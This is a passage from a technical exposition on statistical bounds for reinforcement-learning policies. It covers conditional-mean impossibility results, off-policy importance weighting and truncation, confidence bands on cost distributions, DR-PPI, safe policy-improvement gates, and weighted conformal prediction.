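| 99% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

With this much data, a prediction bound stays close to a quantile of the policy's cost. The actual confidence that the bound is above the mean is therefore close to 1 if that quantile is above the mean and close to 0 if it is below. The exceptions are levels where the quantile and the mean nearly coincide or where, as for A at 97%, the bound is at the edge of a jump. An analyst who asks for 95% confidence gets a bound that is almost certainly above the mean for B and almost certainly below it for A.

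Near-certainty for B requires bringing its prediction bound under 20. To do that, a designer would have to take about 7 off the cost of every episode, which would lower the mean to 11. The confidence limit for the mean is already under 20. If lowering the cost also lowers the reward, the designer gives up reward to meet a constraint that nobody imposed.

### The mean cost from one starting situation

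So far, the confidence interval has been for the mean cost over all episodes. A doctor may instead want the mean cost for patients like the one in front of her. Let X be the starting situation and μ(x) the mean cost of episodes that start from x. If starting situations are continuous and the analyst assumes nothing about how costs depend on them, a confidence interval for μ(x) can't be much narrower than a prediction interval for the next cost from x.

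Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved this for yes-or-no outcomes. Let Y be 1 if an episode costs more than the limit and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the exceedance probability from starting situation x. Consider a method that turns n recorded episodes and a new situation into an interval Ĉ(Xₙ₊₁), and suppose that

P( π(Xₙ₊₁) ∈ Ĉ(Xₙ₊₁) ) ≥ 1 − α

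for every possible distribution of (X, Y). Like marginal coverage, this is an average over the records and the new situation. Barber's theorem is that the same method must then satisfy

P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ Ĉ(Xₙ₊₁) ) ≥ 1 − α

for every nonatomic distribution, meaning one in which no single point has positive probability. Starting situations that include an exact blood pressure or a robot's exact position are of this kind.

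Since Y is either 0 or 1, the interval must include 0 or 1 very often. If π(x) is 0.5 everywhere, a 95% interval must contain both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time, which makes it useless.

Barber also gives the smallest possible expected length. When the exceedance probability is the same number t in every situation, with t at most ½ and α below ½, the expected length is at least 1 − α/(2t) if t is above α, and at least t/(2α) otherwise. If the starting situation does not affect the costs of A or B, the minimum at the 95% level is 0.94 for B, where t = 0.40, and 0.30 for A, where t = 0.03. These minimums do not depend on the number of episodes. By contrast, 1,000 episodes give an interval for the overall exceedance probability that is only about 0.06 wide for B and 0.02 for A. Barber constructs a method whose length approaches the minimum whenever π can be estimated accurately from enough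 data, so no other method can do much better in those cases.

Barber left open whether a similar result holds for outcomes other than 0 and 1, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it does. Any method that covers μ(Xₙ₊₁) with probability 1 − α for every distribution also covers the next cost with probability 1 − α, whenever the starting situations are nonatomic. B's costs are uniform over a range of 20, so at 95% coverage such a method must produce sets with an average length of at least 19, whereas the interval for the overall mean was 0.72 wide.

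Although the theorem requires a valid interval for μ(x) to cover the next cost, a valid prediction interval doesn't have to cover μ(x). A is again the counterexample, if its costs have the same distribution from every starting situation.

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) shows that a 97.5% prediction interval contains the median cost for the new situation with probability at least 95%. An interval that misses the median lies entirely above or below it, so it also misses at least half of the possible costs. The next cost therefore falls outside the interval at least half as often as the median does, so if the cost falls outside at most 2.5% of the time, the median does so at most 5% of the time. This argument doesn't work for the mean, because a bound can miss the mean and still leave out very few costs, as A's does.

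### Why the interval has to be so wide

The proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give builds on Barber's and replaces the true distribution with a nearly indistinguishable one:

1. Draw a very long list of N episodes from the policy, recording each starting situation and its cost. Because the situations are continuous, no two on the list are the same.
2. Imagine a second world in which every episode is a random pick from this list. Each starting situation there has exactly one possible cost, so the mean cost from that situation is that cost.
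3. The method works for every distribution, including this one. In the second world, it therefore covers the next cost with probability at least 1 − α, since the next cost and the mean are the same number.
4. The n recorded episodes and the next one look just like draws from the real policy unless some entry on the list comes up twice. The chance of a repeat is at most n(n + 1)/(2N), or about 0.05% for 1,000 episodes and a list of a billion.
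5. So in the real world the method covers the next cost with probability at least 1 − α minus that small chance. The list can be as long as we like, so the small chance disappears.

If no starting situation repeats, we can't tell from the data whether we have a smooth mean with noisy costs or a jagged mean with no noise. An interval that must be valid in both cases has to be wide enough for the jagged mean.

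Repeats are therefore what matters, and Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, work out how many are enough. They rescale outcomes to lie between 0 and 1 and define an effective support size, M_γ, as the smallest number of starting situations that together have probability at least 1 − γ. They also take the variance of the outcome within each situation and write σ²_β for the β-quantile of these variances. For any β > 0 and any γ between α + β and 1, they prove that

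expected length ≥ ⅓ · σ²_β · (γ − α − β)^1.5 · min{ M_γ^(1/4) / n^(1/2), 1 }.

With continuous situations, M_γ is infinite, the last factor is 1, and the minimum length doesn't depend on n. With M equally likely situations, the interval can shrink towards zero only if M is small compared with n², which is a million for 1,000 episodes. The square appears because the number of pairs of episodes grows roughly as n². A thousand episodes form about 500,000 pairs, so with 10,000 possible situations, about 50 pairs share a situation. With 100 million situations, only about one dataset in 200 contains any pair that does.

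In their proof, a coin toss slightly raises or lowers the mean in each small group of situations, and these shifts can't be detected from the records if repeats are too rare. Unlike the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues, this result bounds the interval's length and doesn't by itself show that the interval covers the next cost.

When M is larger than n but much smaller than n², an informative interval can exist even though most possible situations never appear in the records. Lee and Barber start with a guess at the function μ(x), which can come from any learning algorithm trained on separate data. They use the repeated situations to estimate how far off the guess is on average, then put a margin of roughly that size around the guess for every situation. This is valid because coverage only has to hold on average over situations.

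When situations vary continuously, narrow intervals for a single situation need an assumption, usually that similar situations have similar mean costs. Even then, the intervals can shrink slowly as the number of episodes grows. Barber notes that if the exceedance probability changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the situation, a nearest-neighbour estimate has an error of order n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of episodes and d is the number of measurements that describe the situation. With ten measurements, halving the error takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many episodes. Nobody can confirm the assumption from the records, for the same reason that the proof works.

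### Why the overall mean escapes

None of this applies to the mean over all starting situations, which is what a limit on expected cost constrains. In the second world of the proof, the mean from each situation can change completely, but the overall mean barely changes, because the average of a billion costs drawn from A is typically within 0.003 of 24.7. An interval that contains the overall mean in both worlds can therefore be narrow, and it need not contain individual costs.

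Angelopoulos and colleagues give an explicit interval for the mean within a group of situations, chosen in advance, when all costs lie between known numbers a and b. It is the group's average cost plus or minus

(b − a) √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of recorded episodes in the group. Putting all situations into one group gives an interval for the overall mean. If the analyst knows that B's costs lie between 8 and 28, the margin is ±0.86 with 1,000 episodes and ±0.27 with 10,000. Dividing the 1,000 episodes into ten groups of 100 gives ±2.7 in each. The doctor could use such groups to learn the mean cost for a broad class of patients, though not for patients exactly like hers.

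The confidence interval for the mean needs the known range. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no finite interval for the mean is valid for every distribution when outcomes have no upper or lower limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove this. Costs can't be negative, but the same argument shows that a useful upper limit on their mean still requires a cap on costs. Suppose that one episode of B in a million cost an extra ten million. The mean would rise from 18 to 28, but 999 out of every 1,000 datasets of 1,000 episodes would contain no such episode. A prediction bound doesn't need a cap, because such a rare event changes the probability of covering the next cost by at most one in a million.

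## How are expected cost and cost quantiles bounded from another policy's data?

Costs recorded under one policy give little direct information about another policy's expected cost, so the analyst first has to reweight the recorded episodes to represent those the new policy would produce. The reweighted average is unbiased, but it can be so noisy that a valid confidence interval around it is too wide to be useful.

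### Why the weighted average is unbiased

The probability of an episode is a product with three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting situation, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each outcome. Two policies in the same environment differ only in the action probabilities, so everything else cancels when one product is divided by the other. For an episode h with T steps, this leaves the importance ratio:

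ρ(h) = P_π(h) / P_β(h) = ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the target policy, β is the behaviour policy, and the product runs over the T steps. The analyst can therefore compute ρ without a model of the environment, as long as the records include the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action.

The estimate of expected cost is the average of ρC over the n recorded episodes. Its expectation is

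E_β[ρC] = Σ P_β(h) · (P_π(h) / P_β(h)) · C(h) = Σ P_π(h) · C(h) = E_π[C],

with the sum over all possible episodes. The same calculation works for any function of the episode in place of C. With the constant 1 it gives E_β[ρ] = 1, and with an indicator of a high cost it gives the exceedance probability.

The cancellation requires that every episode the target policy can produce is also possible under the behaviour policy. If some are not, the sum leaves them out. Because costs are nonnegative, the estimate is then too low on average, and a policy that exceeds the cost limit can appear to satisfy it.

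### How fast the ratio grows

Suppose each of ten steps offers two actions. The behaviour policy chooses each with probability 0.5, while the target policy prefers one and chooses it with probability 0.9. Each preferred action multiplies the ratio by 1.8 and each other action multiplies it by 0.2, so the ratio can reach 1.8¹⁰, or about 357.

All ten actions are the preferred ones in 35% of the target policy's episodes but in only one in 1,024 recorded episodes. A dataset of 1,000 recorded episodes has a 38% chance of containing no such episode. If it contains exactly one, that episode carries about a third of the total weight.

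The mean of ρ² measures the loss of information. Each step contributes a factor of 0.5 × (1.8² + 0.2²) = 1.64, so E_β[ρ²] is about 141 over ten steps and about 19,800 over twenty. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted ten-step episodes give about as much information as 1,000/141, or seven, episodes from the target policy.

Behaviour policies that sometimes choose unlikely actions make this worse. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) point out in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* that if each recorded action had a probability as low as 0.1, the ratio could approach 10¹⁰ in ten steps.

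One remedy is to weight each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect a cost already incurred. In the example, a cost at step 3 then has a weight of at most 5.8. This per-decision weighting is also unbiased, and it helps most when costs occur early in the episode.

### Three bounds on the same mean

To turn the weighted average into an upper confidence limit, the analyst needs a bound on how far an average can be from its expectation. Let X₁ to Xₙ be independent values between 0 and b, with sample mean X̄ and sample standard deviation s. Three common upper limits at confidence 1 − δ are:

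- Hoeffding: X̄ + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
- Empirical Bernstein: X̄ + s √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))
- Normal approximation: X̄ + z s/√n, with z = 1.645 for 95%

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so its bound has to hold for the worst distribution on that range. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed spread, and the range appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. Both are valid at every sample size. The normal approximation does not use the range and is valid only as the number of episodes approaches infinity.

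Policy B's costs are uniform between 8 and 28, but suppose the analyst knows only that no episode can cost more than 500. With 1,000 episodes of B itself, the normal approximation gives the limit of 18.3 from earlier. Hoeffding's limit is near 37 and the empirical Bernstein limit is near 23, so neither is low enough to show that the mean is below 20.

The records now come from the behaviour policy in the ten-step example. In this version, the actions don't influence the cost, which isolates the effect of the ratios. The recorded costs therefore have B's distribution too, although the analyst doesn't know this. The largest possible value of ρC is 357 × 500, or about 178,500, and its standard deviation is about 224, compared with 5.8 for C alone. The table uses the true mean and standard deviation in each formula.

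| Upper limit for B's mean | 1,000 episodes of B itself | 1,000 reweighted episodes | Reweighted episodes needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 37 | about 6,900 | about 12 billion |
| Empirical Bernstein | 23 | about 1,600 | about 1.1 million |
| Normal approximation | 18.3 | about 30 | about 34,000 |

The two guaranteed limits are worse than the cap of 500, which the analyst knew before seeing any data. This is why practitioners tend to prefer the normal approximation. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives Hoeffding's interval but remarks that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice.

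But the "95%" limit from the normal approximation falls below the true mean of 18 in about 30% of all datasets, instead of 5%. In the 38% of datasets without an all-preferred episode, the weighted mean averages about 11.7. The standard deviation is also too small, because the missing episodes would have contributed most of it, so the limit is usually near 16.

The self-normalised estimate divides the weighted sum of costs by the sum of the ratios rather than by n, so it always lies between the smallest and largest recorded cost. In the example it stays near 18 even when the all-preferred episodes are missing, because they cost no more than the others. If those episodes were the expensive ones, the estimate would be too low. It also has some bias, and the three formulas above don't apply to it directly because it isn't an average of independent terms. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection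 through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) builds confidence bounds around this estimate, partly to avoid limiting large weights by hand, which requires a threshold that is hard to choose well.

### Truncation, and why an upper bound needs a cap

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to keep a finite-sample guarantee without the enormous range. They work with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and they want a lower limit on the expected return. Let X be a weighted return and Y = min(X, c) the same quantity truncated at a threshold c. Truncation can only reduce the mean, so a lower limit for E[Y] is also a lower limit for E[X]. If all episodes have the same threshold, their limit is

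Ȳ − s_Y √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

which is the lower-limit version of the empirical Bernstein bound with c in place of b. A high threshold leaves the last term large, and a low one throws away too much of the mean. The threshold must not depend on the data in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues choose it from one twentieth of the episodes and compute the limit from the rest.

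They tested this on mountain car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with 20 steps and 100,000 episodes. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 10^9.4. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower limit of −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703. Both limits are useless because the quantity being estimated is already known to lie between 0 and 1. Anderson's bound, which depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, gave 0.055, and truncation gave 0.154.

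In a second test, policies chose advertisements over 20 steps in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. With 2 million recorded episodes, the 95% lower confidence limit on the new policy's expected clicks per episode was 0.077, above the old policy's 0.0765. The new policy's true expected value was 0.086.

For costs, the analyst instead wants an upper limit, and an upper limit for the truncated mean can fall below the true mean. In the ten-step example, truncating ρC at 1,000 lowers its mean from 18 to about 12.6. With enough data, the computed limit approaches 12.6, and the analyst would certify that the mean cost is at most 13 when it is actually 18.

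Chandak, Shankar and Thomas solve this by subtracting a constant before weighting. For any fixed ξ,

E_π[C] = ξ + E_β[ρ(C − ξ)],

because E_β[ρ] = 1. If ξ is the cost cap b, then b − C is never negative. It is the amount by which an episode stays below the cap, and it behaves like a return. Truncation gives a valid lower limit L for the mean of ρ(b − C), and b − L is then a valid upper limit for the expected cost. Without a known cap there is no ξ that makes every difference nonnegative, and the argument breaks down.

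The cap also keeps the bound valid when the behaviour policy never tries some actions. Episodes containing those actions are missing from the records and add nothing to the average of ρ(b − C), which has the same effect as assuming that each of them costs b. This makes the bound looser. Thomas and colleagues prove the corresponding result for returns.

However, a loose cap increases the number of episodes needed. The table shows the standard deviation of ρ(C − ξ) for policy B and the number of reweighted episodes that would bring a normal-approximation limit down to 20. These numbers only indicate the amount of noise, and a guaranteed limit would need more episodes.

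| Constant ξ | Standard deviation | Episodes needed | Is truncation safe for an upper limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 224 | 34,000 | No |
| 18, a good guess of the mean | 68 | 3,200 | No |
| 28, the tightest cap | 137 | 12,600 | Yes |
| 500, a loose cap | 5,700 | 22 million | Yes |

With a cap of 500, every episode of B counts as a large saving, about 482, which the ratios then multiply. Proving a cap near 28 improves the bound more than collecting a thousand times as much data.

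Another option is to truncate the ratio and add an allowance for the cost this removes. If the ratio is limited to c, the mean falls by at most b · E_β[ρ²]/c, since ρ is no larger than ρ²/c whenever it exceeds c. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, use a two-sided bound of this general kind, which assumes a known limit on how far the policies diverge. In the ten-step example, with b = 28 and c = 100, the allowance is about 39, which is more than the cost cap b. This method is useful only when the two policies are fairly similar.

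### Bounds on the whole cost distribution

None of this gives a quantile, because multiplying costs by ratios corrects their mean but not their spread, as Chandak, Shankar and Thomas show for the variance. In the ten-step example, the 95th percentile of ρC is about 45, while B's 95th percentile is 27.

The correction has to apply to the distribution function, F(x) = P(C ≤ x), the share of episodes that cost x or less. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate it as

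F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ · 1{Cᵢ ≤ x},

where 1{Cᵢ ≤ x} is 1 if episode i cost at most x and 0 otherwise. Each episode adds a step of height ρᵢ/n at its own cost. Here is the calculation for five episodes:

| Cost | 6 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Step height | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| F̂ at this cost | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

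The median of the recorded costs is 15, but the estimated median under the target policy is 11. The steps add up to 0.94, so the estimated distribution function never reaches 0.95 and gives no estimate of the 95th percentile. In another dataset, the steps could add up to more than 1. The estimated function is still unbiased at every x, by the same argument as before.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues build a confidence band around F̂ by choosing several costs as key points, κ₁ to κ_K. At each one, F(κ) is the mean of ρ · 1{C ≤ κ}, so any confidence interval for a mean also works for F(κ). They give the interval at κᵢ an error probability δᵢ and make the δᵢ sum to at most δ, so the probability that any interval fails is at most δ. Because F never decreases, F(x) between key points is at least the lower limit at any key point below x and at most the upper limit at any key point above x. These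 limits form two step functions that enclose all of F with probability at least 1 − δ.

The band gives bounds on quantiles. If its lower step function reaches 0.95 at some x, then at least 95% of episodes cost x or less, so the 95th percentile is at most x. The upper limit for the percentile is the smallest such x. If the lower function never reaches 0.95, the only upper limit is the cost cap. The band also gives limits for the mean and CVaR, and all these limits hold simultaneously.

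A quantile bound doesn't need the trick with the cap. It depends on a lower limit for F, and because ρ · 1{C ≤ κ} is never negative, truncation and missing episodes can only make the estimate of F too low. This raises the upper bound on the quantile, so the bound remains valid.

The usual band for unweighted data comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and has the same width everywhere. It doesn't carry over to weighted data, because the steps have unequal heights and need not add up to 1. It is also wider than necessary near the ends. With 1,000 episodes of policy A, the band's one-sided 95% margin is 0.039. F̂ is about 0.97 at a cost of 20, so the lower function there is 0.93, and the bound on A's 95th percentile is 500 although the true value is 19.6.

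Separate intervals at key points do much better. With five key points, each with a one-sided error probability of 1%, and exact binomial limits, the analyst can certify that A's 95th percentile is at most 20 if no more than 34 of the 1,000 episodes cost more than 20. This happens in about 80% of datasets. Using a single key point at 20 with the full 5% error probability is the same as the earlier count of episodes above 20, which certifies the limit in 94% of datasets. One key point is better for checking one fixed limit, and a full band is worth using only if several quantities matter.

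Reweighting increases the number of episodes needed much more than the extra key points do. Suppose A is the target policy and has the ratios of the ten-step example, again unrelated to cost. By the normal approximation, the lower limit for F(20) needs about 920,000 episodes to reach 0.95. Bounding the exceedance probability from above, through the mean of ρ · 1{C > 20}, would take about 28,500, because only the 3% of episodes that cost more than 20 would contribute noise. But truncating the ratios could make that upper limit too low, so this method loses the guarantee that truncation preserves for the lower limit.

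Chandak, Niekum and colleagues tested their bands on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a grid navigation task. Their limits for the mean were competitive with those of Thomas and colleagues, which were designed for the mean alone. Limits for the variance and CVaR needed more data than limits for the median, because the variance and CVaR depend on the tail. The bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on resampled versions of the data, gave much narrower intervals but does not guarantee their coverage.

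The bounds can also allow for a change in conditions after the data were collected. If the target policy's distribution function in the new setting differs from the old one by at most ε at every cost, the analyst subtracts ε from the lower bound on the distribution function. The value of ε can't be estimated from the records, because they predate the change. With ε = 0.02, the upper bound on the 95th percentile becomes the cost at which the original lower bound reached 0.97.

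*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) takes a related approach for problems with one decision per episode. A summary of a distribution is called Lipschitz if it changes by at most a fixed number L times the largest change in the distribution function F. The paper shows that if the estimate of F is within ε of the true function everywhere with probability 1 − δ, then with at least the same probability the errors in all such summaries are at most Lε simultaneously. The mean of a cost capped at 500 has L = 500, so an error of 0.01 in F allows an error of up to 5 in the mean.

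Quantiles are not Lipschitz in the CDF, so a small error in F̂ can cause a large error in a quantile. If F̂ is too low by 0.03 at a cost of 20, the estimated 95th percentile of policy A jumps from about 20 to 500. An analyst therefore has to read bounds on a quantile from the confidence band around F̂ instead of multiplying ε by a constant.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the method to many steps. It uses a doubly robust estimate of F, which combines a model's predictions with weighted corrections from the records and is less noisy when the model is good. For single decisions, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) derives data-dependent bounds on F that don't require the behaviour policy to try every action the target policy might take. It then selects the policy with the best conservative estimate of risk.

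### DR-PPI, a recent interval for the mean

*PERRY* offers a different way to reduce the noise, which is to add synthetic episodes from a generative model. Its method for the overall mean, DR-PPI, combines doubly robust estimation with prediction-powered inference, a technique that uses a small set of real outcomes to correct a large set of predicted ones. (Its other method, CP-Gen, is for a single starting situation.)

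In terms of costs, DR-PPI works as follows:

1. Split the n recorded episodes into two halves and train a generative model on one half.
2. Use the model to simulate N episodes under the target policy and average their costs.
3. For each real episode in the other half, compute ρC and subtract the average cost of several synthetic episodes that start from the same situation under the target policy. Average these differences over the half.
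4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3, repeat with the halves exchanged, and take the mean of the two estimates.

The synthetic costs in steps 2 and 3 have the same expectation because they come from the same model, policy and distribution of starting situations. These expectations cancel, leaving E_β[ρC], the expected cost under the target policy, so a bad model doesn't bias the estimate.

The variance of each half's estimate is s_f²/N + s_b²/(n/2), where s_f² is the variance of the synthetic costs and s_b² is the variance of the differences in step 3. The variance of the final estimate is a quarter of the sum of these two variances, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the final variance. *PERRY* proves that the coverage is at least the stated level in the limit as the numbers of real and synthetic episodes go to infinity, but gives no guarantee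 for a particular n.

The table shows the average reward per episode, the width of several 95% intervals for it, and how often DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value. Plain importance sampling is the weighted average without synthetic data.

| Setting | True value | DR-PPI width | Importance sampling, normal | Importance sampling, bootstrap | DR-PPI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −428.5 | 1,918 | 1,930 | 1,982 | 96% |
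| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | 1.19 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 96% |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 1,976 | 281.8 | 281.9 | 271.7 | 96% |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 98% |

The coverage figures are rough because they come from 50 repetitions, or 25 for HalfCheetah. With 50 repetitions, a method whose true coverage is 90% would show a measured coverage of 96% or more about one time in nine.

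DR-PPI clearly narrows the interval only in the sepsis simulator. The subtracted prediction depends on the starting situation and isn't multiplied by the ratio, so it can remove only the noise from differences between starting situations. For policy B in the ten-step example, the variance of ρC is about 50,000, and at most 33 of that could come from the starting situation, so even a perfect model would leave the interval almost unchanged. DR-PPI's use of synthetic data doesn't harm the interval's validity. The *PERRY* experiments also tried a simpler method, pooling real and synthetic episodes in a weighted average, which gave narrow intervals that missed the true value in all four settings.

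DR-PPI can also underestimate expected cost if its largest ratios are capped. *PERRY* recommends capping them at √n, where n is the number of episodes, when they would make the interval extremely wide, but its theory leaves out the resulting bias. With 1,000 episodes the cap is about 32. In the ten-step example, this lowers the expected estimate of B's mean cost from 18 to 10.9, and a 95% upper confidence limit would usually be near 14, still below 18. The bias disappears as n grows, but in this example that takes about 127,000 episodes, when √n reaches 357.

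DR-PPI's coverage also depends on how accurately the behaviour policy's action probabilities are known. In the inventory simulation, that policy chose among eleven actions with equal probability, about 0.09 each. Coverage fell from 96% to 90% when the assumed probabilities were off by 0.01 for ten of the actions, and to 82% when they were off by 0.02.

### Testing a safety constraint before an update

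A policy-improvement method proposes a new policy, uses the old policy's data to compute an upper limit for the new policy's expected cost, and deploys the new policy only if that limit is below the permitted cost. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) applies this check to several safety requirements at once. A violation costs 1 and ends the episode, so the expected undiscounted cost is the probability of a violation.

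Their algorithm trains the candidate on one part of the records and tests it on the rest. For k requirements, it computes k upper limits at error level δ/k, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. If every upper limit is low enough, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise, the algorithm revises the candidate and tests again, and it keeps the current policy if no candidate passes. A candidate often fails only because there are too few records. In the ten-step example with a cost limit of 20, the test would reject policy B in most datasets of 1,000 episodes, although B meets that limit.

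The gate's reliability depends on its upper limit. Berducci and Grosu compute this limit by applying Student's t, a version of the normal approximation, to the weighted costs, and justify it by the central limit theorem. This can fail completely when violations are rare. If the test records contain no violation, every weighted cost is 0, so the sample mean, the standard deviation and the upper limit are also 0, whatever the candidate's true probability of a violation. If the behaviour policy violates a requirement in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, 37% of datasets of 1,000 episodes contain no violation.

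The records are much more informative when the target policy is close to the one that generated them. If the target policy chooses the preferred action with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the factor per step falls from 1.64 to 1.01, and 1,000 records are about as informative as 900 episodes of the new policy. Under the same assumptions, the normal-approximation limit for B's mean is then 18.4. An operator can deploy a slightly changed policy, collect new records, and then update the policy again.

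However, each step is another chance to make a mistake. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) guarantee that a single run returns a policy below the chosen performance level with probability at most δ. For repeated runs, the published paper bounded the error probability by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ for k iterations, which is at most 50% for ten iterations at δ = 0.05. Error probabilities also add up in Berducci and Grosu's inner loop, which tests revised candidates on the same held-out records until one passes, but their proof accounts for only one test per requirement. Under this bound, keeping the overall error probability to 5% over ten tests would require a limit of 0.5% on each test.

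## How is one future episode's cost bounded from another policy's data?

The conformal upper bound on the next episode's cost requires the recorded and future episodes to be exchangeable, which they generally aren't when another policy produced the records. Suppose the behaviour policy has disasters costing 500 in 0.5% of its episodes and otherwise has costs uniform between 0 and 20. Policy A differs only in having these disasters in 3% of episodes. With 1,000 episodes recorded under the behaviour policy, the ordinary 99% bound is usually about 19.9, but A's cost exceeds 19.9 in about 3.5% of episodes instead of 1%.

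To correct for the change of policy, weighted conformal prediction weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely it is under the target policy than under the policy that generated it. The next episode, which has not yet been observed, also needs a weight.

### The weighted quantile

Take n recorded episodes as calibration data, with starting situations X₁ to Xₙ and costs C₁ to Cₙ. To find which costs to include in the prediction set for a new episode that starts from x:

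1. Compute a score for each recorded episode. The simplest score is the cost itself. Another is the amount by which the cost exceeds a model's prediction.
2. Give each recorded episode the weight w(Xᵢ, Cᵢ). This is the probability of its starting situation and cost under the target policy, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy.
3. Choose a candidate cost c for the new episode, compute its weight w(x, c), and place that weight at a score of infinity.
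4. Divide all n + 1 weights by their sum. The weighted quantile is the smallest score at which the running total of these shares reaches 1 − α.
5. Keep c if its own score is no higher than the weighted quantile, then repeat steps 3 to 5 for other candidates.

The upper bound is the largest cost in the resulting set. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, which introduced the method, only the distribution of starting situations changes. The weight then doesn't depend on the candidate cost, so a single quantile is enough. Changing the policy keeps that distribution the same but changes the costs that follow, so each candidate cost needs its own calculation.

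In a small example, the five costs used earlier, 6, 11, 15, 19 and 26, have weights 0.5, 2.0, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to 4.7. The level is 80% because five episodes are too few for a 95% bound, even without weights. The table shows the weighted quantile for three possible weights of the candidate.

| Candidate's weight | Share at or below 15 | Share at or below 19 | Share at or below 26 | Share at infinity | 80% quantile |
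|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 85% | 90% | 10% | 19 |
| 1.0 | 51% | 77% | 82% | 18% | 26 |
| 1.5 | 47% | 71% | 76% | 24% | infinite |

A candidate cost of 22 drops out if its weight is 0.5 and stays in if its weight is 1.0. If its weight is 1.5, the five recorded episodes hold only 76% of the total weight, so the 80% quantile is infinite and any candidate with that weight stays in, however high. If arbitrarily high costs have such a weight, the upper bound is also infinite, and the analyst can only use a known cost cap.

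The quantile is infinite when the candidate's weight exceeds α/(1 − α) times the sum of the recorded weights. Recorded weights average about 1, so with 1,000 episodes and a 95% level, the quantile becomes infinite once a candidate is about 53 times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy. When all weights equal 1, a finite 95% bound needs at least 19 episodes.

In the opening example, a disaster has weight 3/0.5 = 6 and every other cost has weight 0.97. The weighted 99% bound for A is 500 unless the 1,000 records contain no disaster, which happens in about 0.7% of datasets.

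### Why the weights restore coverage

Suppose we have a list of all n + 1 pairs of starting situation and cost, but don't know which pair is from the new episode. If pair i is the new one, the probability of the list is pair i's probability under the target policy times the other pairs' probabilities under the behaviour policy. This equals wᵢ times the product of all n + 1 behaviour probabilities. That product is the same for every i, so the chance that pair i is the new one is wᵢ divided by the sum of the weights.

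The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted list, and it is at or below the list's 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Moving the new episode's own weight to infinity can only raise the quantile, so

P( Cₙ₊₁ ∈ Ĉ(Xₙ₊₁) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where Ĉ is the prediction set, the n records come from the behaviour policy and the next episode comes from the target policy. The argument assumes that the weights are exact and that the behaviour policy can produce every episode the target policy can.

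As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee for the next cost holds on average over calibration datasets and starting situations. This applies to every method below. Taufiq and colleagues suggest running the procedure separately on groups chosen in advance, such as men and women. Each group then has its own guarantee, but it is based on fewer records.

### One decision per episode

With a single decision, the weight has a simple form. For each policy, the probability of cost c from situation x is an average over actions of the probability of c given x and the action, and the weight is the ratio of the two averages. Suppose the target policy gives a high dose to 90% of patients like this one, while the behaviour policy gave it to 50%. If a cost of 25 has probability density 0.01 after a high dose and 0.05 after a low dose, its weight is

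(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.47.

Taufiq and colleagues estimate these averages from training data kept separate from the calibration data. They fit a model of the outcome given the situation and action. If the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown, they also fit a model of that policy. To weight a candidate outcome, they draw actions from each policy, average the outcome model's density for that candidate over each set of draws, and take the ratio of the two averages. They check a grid of candidate outcomes for each new situation.

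The outcome model appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so some of the model's errors cancel. If the two policies were identical, the weight would be 1 however bad the model was. An analyst could instead use the model to simulate outcomes under the target policy and take the interval from their quantiles, but any error in the model would then directly affect the interval.

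Taufiq and colleagues compared these approaches on simulated data with four actions, 5,000 calibration points and a target coverage of 90%. The table gives averages over ten runs for the target policy farthest from the behaviour policy.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
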